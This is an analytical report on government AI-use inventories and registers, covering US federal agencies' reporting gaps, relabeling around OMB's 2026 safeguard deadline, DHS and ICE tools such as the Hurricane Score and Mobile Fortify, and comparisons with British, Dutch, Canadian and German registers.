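The Justice Department and VA account for most of this movement. On four questions about procurement, data, personal information and security, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers and VA left 84% of the new blanks. In 2024 the Justice Department had not answered the question about personal information for any use where it was required, and in 2025 it answered for all of them. VA had answered that question for nearly all its entries in 2024, but in 2025 left it blank in all 159 entries where it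 was required. Among the linked uses, VA accounted for 76 of the 90 answers about personal information that disappeared.

The Justice Department's improvement is welcome, but it also makes the department's earlier publicity look foolish. On its *AI Inventory* page, the department promised "an unprecedented level of quality, comprehensiveness, and transparency" in the 2024 edition, which had many blanks.

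Das and colleagues counted any substantive text as an answer without judging what it said, so more answers do not always mean more information. Agencies left far fewer blanks about demographic variables in 2025 than in 2024, yet the number of entries that named the variables fell from 65 to 36. Some agencies instead gave a general assurance that they complied with the law. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) sorts AI uses along three dimensions but found enough information to place only 1,140 of the 3,611 entries for 2025.

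Readers can lose information about a system from one inventory to the next, as with VA's Care Assessment Needs Score, which estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death. In its 2024 entry, VA said the data included patients' medical conditions, laboratory results, medications, vital signs and social circumstances. It listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as model variables. It also said the use did not involve personally identifiable information.

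In 2025 VA left all three questions blank, although nothing in the entry indicates that the system had changed. Someone who read only the 2025 entry would not know that race or ethnicity might affect the score, and might not think to ask whether it works equally well for veterans of different races. That reader would also miss a puzzling claim in the 2024 entry, since it is hard to see how VA could score individual patients from their medical records without using personal information that it holds. Perhaps VA understood the question in some technical sense, or perhaps the 2024 answer was wrong. If it was wrong, VA should have corrected it, because a blank hides the problem from anyone who doesn't have the 2024 file.

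Agencies also rewrote answers from one year to the next. In 2024, VA compared Nediser, a radiology tool, to a resident doctor who drafts reports for a senior radiologist to review. In 2025, VA wrote only that the tool "always requires human in the loop", which tells readers much less about who checks the work. Das and colleagues also found unexplained revisions to the Hurricane Score entry, including its answer on appeals.

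### Checking the inventory against other federal records

Readers may be able to recover some of this information from documents that agencies publish for other reasons. Emma Lurie and colleagues tried this in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), which Das and colleagues consider the closest precedent for their own study. Lurie's team compared the inventory with system-of-records notices, which agencies must publish when they keep files on people that they can retrieve by name or number. They also compared it with information collection requests, which agencies submit to OMB before asking members of the public the same questions. Finally, they matched inventory entries from 2024 to 2025.

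This is a promising way to test an inventory because the other records have different legal bases and often different authors. For instance, a notice describing the patient records behind the Care Assessment Needs Score could help show whether the 2024 answer about personal information was right. But Lurie and colleagues found this difficult because no shared ID connects an AI use to its notices, one record may cover a whole database while another covers a single tool, and the inventory comes out only once a year.

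### Carelessness, delay or performance?

Much of the information that disappeared between 2024 and 2025 did so because OMB changed its forms. Das and colleagues rightly did not count answers as lost when OMB had dropped the question. The changes are a much weaker explanation for the answers VA left blank about personal information, because OMB had only renamed that field.

A change of staff or procedure is more plausible there. VA would hardly have needed to leave the same question blank in 159 entries to hide something about one awkward system. The uniformity suggests a department-wide decision or a mistake in compiling the file. The Justice Department's sudden improvement probably has a similarly mundane cause. The blanks still matter because, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), these two departments held 269 of the 351 uses rated rights- or safety-impacting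 that year. How they fill in their inventories therefore determines most of what the public can learn about the government's riskiest AI.

Some blanks may also have been temporary. A 43-day government shutdown pushed the deadline for publishing the 2025 inventories from December 2 to January 28, FedScoop reported. OMB also told agencies to update them, where appropriate, to reflect compliance with the April 2026 deadline for safeguards. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on February 10. By May its spreadsheet and plain-text version had dates four weeks apart, so the two copies might differ. Das and colleagues used the consolidated files as they stood in April. VA later completed most of its missing safeguard answers and moved the remaining uses to categories that did not require them. DHS revised its inventory in July.

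Delay is a poor excuse in the case of the Care Assessment Needs Score, though, because VA had written the answers a year earlier and could have copied them.

VA's blanks are ordinary noncompliance because they leave a required field empty, and they are easy to spot. The Justice Department's 32 identical sentences are much closer to performative compliance, even though its inventory looks more complete than VA's. The department filled in the required field, but outsiders still cannot tell whether anyone examined the individual systems. It is unknown whether the department's practices stayed the same, so the charge is plausible but unproven.

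An answer about safeguards can be missing from the latest release because OMB removed the question, the agency reclassified the use, somebody left the field blank, or the AI itself changed. Das and colleagues point out that readers of the release cannot tell these four cases apart, though only the last involves a change in what the government does with AI. The consolidated file also does not distinguish an answer that an agency never gave from one that it has updated elsewhere.

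Someone who keeps the old files can rule out a few of these possibilities. GitHub also stores earlier versions of the files OMB uploads there, and OMB had saved nine sets of changes to its 2024 collection. A reader could compare those versions to find when an answer disappeared from OMB's copy, but would still have to ask the agency why it was removed.

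## Did reporting change what US agencies did with their AI?

The best available test is OMB's April 3, 2026, deadline for agencies to apply minimum safeguards to their deployed high-impact AI or stop using it. That spring and summer, agencies switched off a few tools, relabeled some others, and filled in answers that had been blank for many more.

### The safeguards and the ways around them

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 lists seven minimum practices. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

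- test the AI before deploying it, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment, which a reviewer who didn't help develop the AI must examine and an official must sign
- monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
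- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these requirements to the Biden administration's memorandum, which gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to comply.

An agency that can't meet a requirement may still be able to keep using the tool. Its chief AI officer can waive the requirement after finding that it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency can also call the use a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. Or the agency can decide that the use isn't high-impact after all.

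### What agencies had done by April

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied.

VA completed the most safeguard answers, filling in all nine fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. These are presumably the 94 systems whose potential impacts VA had earlier left blank.

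The deadline evidently got VA to report, but it is much less clear that VA did anything to the 90 tools. Doctors may have tested some of them years ago without anyone recording it in the inventory, or VA may have rushed through the assessments in March. The form has no question about when an agency put a safeguard in place, so VA's answers would be the same in either case.

The Labor Department also said it had finished and had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. Its updated inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. The previous version had no risk levels, so a reader can't tell whether Labor stopped using anything risky.

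NASA said it had removed noncompliant uses and that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails. But in its updated inventory, NASA said it was still developing monitoring for that tool and had not completed an independent review. The inventory was useful here because a reporter could compare the agency's statement with its own entry and see that they didn't match.

The State Department told FedScoop that it had not decommissioned anything, but its new inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired. The department had completed some of the safeguards for its other two high-impact uses but gave no information about appeals for either.

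The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The EPA did the same with a records management system. Energy may well have been right, since a general office assistant is not obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the change left Energy with no high-impact uses, and it didn't have to complete any safeguards. The EPA still had one deployed high-impact use that didn't meet all the requirements, and it described its compliance work as "underway".

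Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered the reporters. These are some of the departments that matter most. Justice and DHS, for example, use AI in law enforcement, where a bad output can contribute to someone's arrest.

Some agencies had little to report. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to terminate any use, but its inventory doesn't sort uses by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, though the Small Business Administration's inspector general later disputed the agency's view of its fraud-detection pilot.

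Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Department of Energy had one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it waived an independent review that it didn't have to conduct. The lack of waivers could be a sign of good compliance, but agencies can also avoid needing a waiver by labeling a use "not high-impact," which takes much less paperwork.

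### Homeland Security's two inventories

DHS published its 2025 AI inventory on January 28, 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported more than 200 active uses, nearly 37% more than in July 2025. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common purpose.

DHS rated 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". The second group included ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as rap sheets and warrants to help ICE officers find people. DHS reasoned that the tool only outputs addresses in a standard format, and that these addresses are not a principal basis for any decision. That may be literally true, but officers presumably use the addresses to go and find people.

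DHS did not update this inventory until July. FedScoop compared the two versions and found that DHS had generally filled in the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses and changed the status of several tools.

| Use | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (border agency) | High-impact, with safeguard answers | Presumed high-impact but determined not; answers erased |
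| Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed; safeguards "in-progress" | Pilot; answers erased |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment, no start date | Deployed, with a June 2025 start date |
| Answer Engine (airport security) | Not rated high-impact | High-impact |
| AskTSA (airport security) | Deployed | Entry deleted |
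| Hurricane Score (ICE) | High-impact, deployed | Retired |
| AI-assisted resume screening (ICE) | High-impact, deployed | Retired |
| FLIR 280 HD (Coast Guard) | High-impact, pilot | Retired |
| Source code development (border agency) | Not high-impact, pre-deployment | Retired |

The change to the traveler identity tool is hard to defend. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave no reason for the downgrade, although OMB's form requires one for that label. It also erased answers it had already written. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that studies technology policy, called the tool's entry perhaps the most troubling in the update. For the consular database, which helps immigration officers screen visa applicants, DHS at least explained that it considers the tool an advanced search function.

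ICE's license-plate tool looks even more like relabeling. It had been operating since September 2025. OMB presumes that tracking private vehicles over time in public places is high-impact, but in January ICE had finished none of the safeguards required for high-impact uses. By July ICE was calling the tool a pilot, which exempted it from those safeguards. The new label would be fair if ICE had cut the tool back to a few offices and set an end date, but ICE gave no justification for the change.

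ICE's translation tool had been running for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. ICE used it in immigration interviews, where a mistranslated answer could damage someone's case. Bowman praised the new entry for disclosing the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them. The entry made the inventory more accurate, but the information would have been most useful much earlier.

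Of the four retired uses, the coding tool had never been listed as deployed, and the resume-screening tool is the one most likely to have been retired because of the deadline. ICE began using it in January 2026 to score job applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4, while its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review were still in progress. OMB's rule required ICE to finish this work by April or stop using the tool, and by July ICE had stopped. However, NBC News had reported that an error in an AI resume-screening tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training. If it was the same tool, ICE may have retired it because of the error or the bad publicity.

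### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score, ICE's rating of how likely a person under supervision was to abscond, had drawn criticism long before the deadline. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, questioned its fairness in 2024. The group's director, Paromita Shah, warned that people scored as flight risks were more likely to stay in detention, where it is harder to prepare a legal defense (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024, *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*). That December, members of Congress wrote to DHS asking it to suspend or cancel its AI tools, including the Hurricane Score, until proper guidelines were in place (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024). DHS shut down a handful of AI programs by the end of the year, including one that analyzed the text of asylum applications, but kept the Hurricane Score, according to Tech Policy Press.

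ICE then changed its description of the tool, according to Das and colleagues, who compared its entries. In 2024 it acknowledged false positives and bias, and said it addressed both through error analysis and performance monitoring. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives and presented the score as "one of many factors" in an officer's decision. It also dropped country of origin from the list of demographic variables. ICE said in 2024 that people could contest an outcome through an established fallback and escalation process, but in 2025 it chose the answer that law, operational limitations or government guidance precluded an appeal. ICE did not explain any of these changes.

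The most important change is that the 2025 entry no longer lists country of origin. The two entries don't show whether ICE removed the variable from the model or only from the description. If ICE removed it from the model, it made a substantial change to a tool that critics suspected of discrimination, and it should have said so. If ICE removed it only from the description, the 2025 entry is misleading.

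By July 2026 ICE had retired the score without a public explanation. Outside pressure may have been a cause, but ICE had kept the tool for more than a year after the letters of 2024. The April deadline is not a convincing explanation either. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 already listed most of the safeguards as in place, so on paper the department had little reason to discontinue the tool.

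A change in immigration policy may better explain the tool's disappearance. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of ankle monitors ignites surveillance, privacy concerns* reported in July 2025 that ICE had ordered its agents to put most adults in the supervision program on GPS ankle monitors. A score that helps officers decide who needs stricter tracking is much less useful if nearly everyone is tracked that strictly. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since DHS still listed the score as deployed six months later. But if this explanation is right, the tool disappeared because ICE had become stricter with everyone, and the inventory would record that the same way as a decision to drop an unfair model.

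### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and the app searches government records and returns the names and dates of birth of possible matches.

The public learned about the app in June 2025 from leaked emails reported by 404 Media, a technology news site, rather than from an inventory. That September, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In November, a coalition objected in a letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, that ICE was treating the app's results as a definitive determination of immigration status. The latest known DHS policy barred using facial recognition as the sole basis for enforcement.

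The January 2026 inventory did add official facts. DHS listed the app for both ICE and CBP, gave May 2025 as the date of first use and classified it as high-impact. It also named NEC as the vendor, whose identity Biometric Update noted had been unclear since the first reports. Most damagingly, FedScoop found that ICE had deployed the app without completing an impact assessment or identifying its potential impacts. ICE had not finished its monitoring protocols and had no established fail-safe or appeal process.

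WIRED soon reported that agents were using the app widely although neither agency had published a privacy impact assessment, as recounted in Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*. Within a week of the inventory's release, Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) described the size of the government databases behind the app, based on federal records.

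Illinois and Chicago also sued in January 2026. According to Vanderbilt Law School, they alleged that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. The inventory probably did not prompt the suit, because it came out only at the end of that month. DHS said the app was subject to "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on data use. But according to an internal document obtained by 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and DHS would keep the images for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

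Despite this, the app was still in use in April, and DHS had not published any evidence that the missing safeguards were in place. Either ICE had completed them without updating the inventory or it was breaking OMB's rule, and outsiders could not tell which. In June, Cox reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a facial recognition app for checking immigration status. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) criticized the plan as an expansion of technology that ICE had never shown to work.

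Publishing the entry was still worthwhile because DHS would have trouble disputing its own statement that a deployed, high-impact app had no appeal process, whereas it could dismiss a leaked email as outdated or incomplete. That admission could help a court or a congressional committee later. So far, the inventory has improved public knowledge of Mobile Fortify but has had no visible effect on how ICE uses it.

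### Shutdowns and staff cuts

In December 2024, DHS said its AI inventory showed that it was "exceeding government-wide standards" on transparency, accountability and responsible use (DHS, 2024).

Agencies had some reason to be late in 2026. A shutdown had delayed the inventories, and DHS had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days when the April deadline passed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this didn't excuse missing a legal obligation, because everyone knew the deadline was coming. OMB had given agencies a year's notice, and they had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

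A government shutdown is a reasonable excuse for submitting a spreadsheet late, but a poor one for continuing to use a tool without safeguards, because the agency could have switched the tool off.

Staffing is a more serious problem because it affects the safeguards themselves. Rudolf Rojas, a technology official at USDA, said in October 2026 that keeping a person involved in every AI task was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted to let AI agents work with minimal privileges while the department continuously monitored its networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at CBP, supported keeping humans involved.

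Rojas seems to have been talking mostly about routine technology work, and one official's remarks don't show that USDA has dropped oversight of its high-impact uses. But human oversight takes staff time every day, unlike an impact assessment, which an agency can finish and file. An agency that truthfully reported good oversight in April could lose it by October without its inventory changing.

In its review of the year after OMB's memorandum, CDT (2026) also pointed to reduced resources and unclear requirements. It concluded that agencies had made "progress on paper" but had gaps in practice.

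### Telling a real change from a new label

The evidence that the deadline changed some agencies' behavior is decent but limited. VA pulled back four deployed AI uses, Labor and NASA said they had stopped noncompliant ones, and ICE dropped a resume screener that had been running with unfinished safeguards. The deadline probably influenced at least some of these decisions. But agencies often retire software for ordinary reasons, and none of these agencies has publicly shown that it would have kept a particular tool without the deadline.

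Better records could settle many of these cases. An agency that retires a tool could publish when it was last used, why it was retired and what replaced it. The number of users and an end date would show whether ICE's license-plate pilot had really shrunk. A downgrade would be more believable if the agency had also changed its instructions to staff, for example by forbidding them to act on the tool's output alone. A "yes" on testing would be more credible with dated results from before and after a repair.

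Outsiders would also need to know that a tool missing from the public list was no longer in use. In June 2026, Biometric Update described a report alleging that DHS kept more than 60 AI uses on an internal inventory that it had not disclosed.

Even good records would not isolate the effect of reporting. OMB ordered agencies both to adopt safeguards and to report on them, so an agency that fixed a tool may have been following the order to adopt safeguards rather than reacting to publicity. No study has compared agencies that had to report publicly with similar agencies that did not, as researchers have done with disclosure rules in some other fields. Das and colleagues relied on agencies' public accounts and did not observe what the agencies did.

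The Defense Department comes closest to being a comparison group. OMB exempts it from the inventory but still requires it to follow the minimum safeguards, from which only the intelligence agencies are exempt. In principle, a researcher could check whether civilian agencies, which have to publish inventories, adopted the safeguards more often than the Defense Department did. But the department differs from civilian agencies in many other ways, and without an inventory there is no public list of its high-impact uses to start from.

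## What happened when other governments moved from voluntary to required registers?

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had mandatory lists of AI uses, and another ten had voluntary ones. The United Kingdom has tried both approaches with much the same form, so it offers the clearest before-and-after comparison.

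### Britain's slow mandate

The UK government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template for each algorithmic tool they use, and the government publishes the completed records on its website. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, supports the standard by citing scandals such as the algorithm that estimated British exam grades in 2020 and favored private school students. It argues that secrecy made these scandals worse, because outsiders could have helped find the risks before anyone used the tools.

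Hardly any public body filled in the template while it was voluntary. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. Only about six were therefore added in the template's first two and a half years.

The government made the standard mandatory for its departments on February 6, 2024. The OECD article dates the mandate to 2025, an understandable mistake because the mandate had little visible effect for most of 2024. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*, only two records appeared in 2024 before the Guardian covered the subject in November. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent"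 about algorithms. The number of records then rose to 59 in May 2025, 125 in April 2026 and 133 by mid-2026, when Das and Guha collected their data.

Some of the delay was administrative. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) said in March that officials would spend the year working out which organizations and tools the duty covered, and the government did not publish the final rules until December. But the timing also suggests that announcing the duty achieved less than what followed, which included settled rules, help from a central team, bad publicity and a deadline at the end of 2025. These came too close together to separate their effects.

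The mandate also can't explain all of the growth. The Government Digital Service said it had published 36 records in the months before May 2025, and 10 of them came from local government and the devolved administrations, such as Scotland's, which did not have to publish any.

### What departments must publish, and what they can withhold

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts directly with the public, once it reaches the pilot stage. A tool that scores benefit applicants counts even if an official makes the final decision, but a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarize meetings does not. The requirement covers government departments and the more independent public bodies that serve the public.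 Local councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily.

This narrow scope is sensible, but it means the British and American totals aren't comparable. The US inventory is about 27 times as long, partly because it includes many internal tools that the British rules exclude.

The exemptions come from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request information from public bodies. Officials are supposed to treat the full record as if someone had requested it, and remove whatever the law would let them withhold. Under the policy, they should give a vaguer description where possible rather than withhold a whole field, and be careful about claiming commercial secrecy. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish no record. The government expects this to be unusual, but readers cannot count such cases.

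The imaginary request is a clever way to use rules that officials already know, but it lacks the most useful part of a real request, the right to complain about a refusal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. The department both makes the imaginary request and judges it, so nobody challenges its decision.

The policy also sets no penalty for a department that omits a tool or describes it wrongly. Australia's agency-level AI statements have the same weakness, according to ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*.

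The British government nevertheless considers its register a success. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every tool they had identified by March that year as falling within the rules. The Government Digital Service overstates the result when it says this provides "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used" in central government services. Departments listed the tools themselves, so a department that overlooked one would still have met the target. The target also left out public bodies outside the main departments and any tool that a department adopted after March.

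In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. It announced that officials had analyzed published records and gained "insights", but gave no results. Reading the records could show whether they are clear, but to learn whether they increase trust, someone would have to survey both people who had read one and people who hadn't.

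Trust is also a poor measure of whether a register works. A frank record about a biased tool would probably lower trust, even though it would be far more useful for accountability than a reassuring one that could raise trust.

### The benefits model that was missing

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who can't cover their bills before their first payment can request an advance. DWP uses a machine learning model to flag requests that might be fraudulent, and an employee then decides whether to pay. The model profiled around one million people in a single year, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

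Auditors revealed DWP's use of machine learning before the register did. According to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, a National Audit Office report of July 2022 was the first to confirm that DWP was using it to detect Universal Credit fraud. The department had refused many earlier requests for details. The ATRS already existed, so DWP could have published a record voluntarily.

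In February 2024, the month of the mandate, DWP analyzed whether the model treated groups of claimants differently. Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it analyzed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP did not analyze race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The department concluded that there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, partly because a person always made the decision.

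A disparity does not prove discrimination, because fraud may be more common in some groups of requests. But DWP redacted the details readers needed to judge this, including which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly and whether disabled people did better or worse than others.

The register had no record of the model at that time. DWP did not publish one until December 16, 2025, 22 months after the mandate and about a year after the press reported on the analysis.

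By then DWP had published a second study, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment released that July. It compares how often the model flagged requests from each group with how often employees then refused the flagged requests. If both rates are higher for a group, DWP takes this as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. Both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44. In other age groups, the model flagged people more often but was right less often. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees refused the two groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates. DWP admitted that the model was not working as well as it expected for some age groups, and decided to retrain it.

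This test is useful, but it counts every refusal as a correct flag, so it can't reveal employees' mistakes. It also covered only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional questions about the others.

DWP's register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, is better than the US entry for the Hurricane Score in several ways. DWP says it mixes flagged requests with randomly chosen ones and does not tell staff which are which, a good precaution against staff simply deferring to the model. It reports that legitimate claimants whom the model flags typically wait one day longer for their money. The entry also links to the July assessment, so readers can check its fairness claims against published statistics.

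Other parts of the entry are much weaker. DWP gives the same answer under "Impact assessments" and "Risks and mitigations", that there are "minimal concerns" about discrimination. It does not mention the findings on age and nationality or the decision to retrain the model, so readers have to follow the link to learn about them. It also says the model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection, but not how much fraud random selection finds. If 5% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, for example, the model would be right about 15% of the time and 85% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

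DWP withheld 17 fields completely, including the model's name, the amount of data used to develop it and the scale of its use. For each, it cites only section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement, though the ATRS policy recommends giving a general explanation. Some secrecy is reasonable because fraudsters could exploit a list of the model's inputs. But it is hard to see how they could exploit the number of people scored, especially since Big Brother Watch had published an estimate of that number and DWP says in the same entry that it paid 1.4 million advances in a year.

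### An outside count in the Netherlands

The Dutch government opened its national register in 2022 and lists simple algorithms there as well as AI. Dutch auditors have collected their own list of AI systems from across the government and checked how many were in the register, which American auditors have not done. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports that 70 government organizations told the auditors about 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register.

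That figure sounds worse than it is. The court's full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), shows that organizations were using only 120 of the 433 systems, while 141 had been discontinued and 167 were still experiments. Organizations did not have to register every AI system, and national policy gave them until the end of 2025 to register the "impactful" ones. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18% of the AI in use, which is still low but more than three times the headline figure.

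However, the true coverage may have been lower, because the auditors relied on what organizations told them and did not check whether the answers were complete. An organization that forgot to register a system could easily have forgotten to tell the auditors about it too. The auditors also excluded military and national security systems, along with civil servants' personal use of tools such as ChatGPT.

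The auditors also gave reasons to doubt the risk ratings. Three organizations used AI to compare fingerprints, and one rated it minimal risk, one limited and one high. They may have used it for different purposes, which would justify different ratings under EU law. But Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice president, warned that organizations, which rate their own systems, have an incentive to choose the lowest category because it brings the fewest requirements. For more than half of the systems in use or being tested, organizations had not assessed the risks or did not know whether they had.

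The register has grown since then. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that the number of entries had risen from 675 in January 2025 to 1,000 by September. Das and Guha found 1,507 in mid-2026. These totals include simple algorithms, so they can't be compared with the auditors' count of 433 AI systems, and they don't show whether coverage has improved.

In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet conceded that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). One ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it planned to finish registering its impactful algorithms by the end of 2026, a year after the national target.

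The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which runs programs for businesses, shows how many algorithms an organization can miss. It had published four over several years. It then set up a task force to look for more, which identified 38, and the agency published nine of them, bringing its total to 13, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. The others may not have belonged in the register, but the agency had to find them before it could decide.

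Dutch members of parliament asked in January 2025 whether the government should make registration a legal duty, and the government reported back that September. Anyone drafting such a law would have little existing Dutch law to build on. *Netherlands* (2026), a law article published in February, notes that no national act defines automated administrative decisions.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a European database of high-risk AI systems. The database was not yet public when Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato checked it for *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). It will also have a non-public section for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A European version of the Hurricane Score would probably be listed there, so the people it scored could not see the entry.

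### The systems that registers leave out

When Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in 2020, a white paper by Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio presented them as a way to achieve transparency and civic participation. The basic argument is good, because with a register citizens don't have to find each system themselves.

Some evidence also suggests that registers help the officials who fill them in. In a 2024 study described by Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made Dutch civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what legal basis it had and how they were managing its risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But the oversight bodies and civil society groups in her study found the published information of limited use. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had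 registered nothing.

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made a more fundamental objection in their 2022 article *Dutch Comfort*. As Peljto and colleagues summarize it, the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontroversial uses of AI and left out sensitive ones, such as detecting welfare fraud and predicting crime. Cath and Jansen regard this selection as a political choice and warn that the result can be "ethics theater". Residents who see only harmless systems listed might easily conclude that all of the city's AI is harmless. A city that registers a system after deploying it also presents the decision to use it as settled, when residents may have wanted to debate that decision.

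The British mandate partly answers this objection, since the register now lists DWP's fraud model, the kind of system that Cath and Jansen found missing. Canada's register is less reassuring. Das and colleagues found entries from only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but the register does not show which.

Das and colleagues could not find a listing for Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers had raised concerns about Chinook for years. The immigration department may have listed it under another name or decided that it was not AI. Either way, a visa applicant who searched for Chinook would find nothing.

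Listed systems can be nearly as hard to understand. Canada's border agency has an entry for Fuzzy Search, which flags travelers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag automatically leads to a search or is only a hint. Across the register, agencies rarely explain how they train staff to interpret results or recognize errors. Many describe the AI as accurate and efficient without mentioning any uncertainty. Das and colleagues argue that this presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions that people might want to contest. Cath and Jansen make a similar complaint.

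Canada also shows that a requirement to publish can fail even when no register is involved. Since 2019 it has required federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4% had a public government assessment. Some of the rest may not have needed one, but others probably did.

Germany has no mandatory national register, so it roughly shows what a government can achieve without a mandate. Its federal administration runs the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), which agencies join voluntarily. Peljto and colleagues report that it opened in January 2025 with 46 AI applications in use and had 115 by May 2026. The British register grew faster than the German one, but the German figures suggest the British one might have grown somewhat even without a mandate.

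The German entries have serious gaps. The marketplace has fields for data protection assessments, but they were blank for every system Peljto and colleagues examined, and agencies gave no reason. The federal police and the federal criminal police had no entries at all. The operators publish no rules on when agencies must update an entry. It is unclear whether they keep earlier versions, so readers may be unable to tell what an agency has changed.

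### What the forms ask

Even a complete register is of limited use if its form leaves out important questions. Das and Guha compared national and international registers by reducing their forms to 23 common topics. They refer to 17 registers, although the number of pairs they compared implies 16. Every register recorded each system's name and the organization responsible for it, but few recorded what an affected person would want to know.

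| Topic | Registers that ask, according to Das and Guha |
|---|---|
| System name and responsible organization | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage of development or use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
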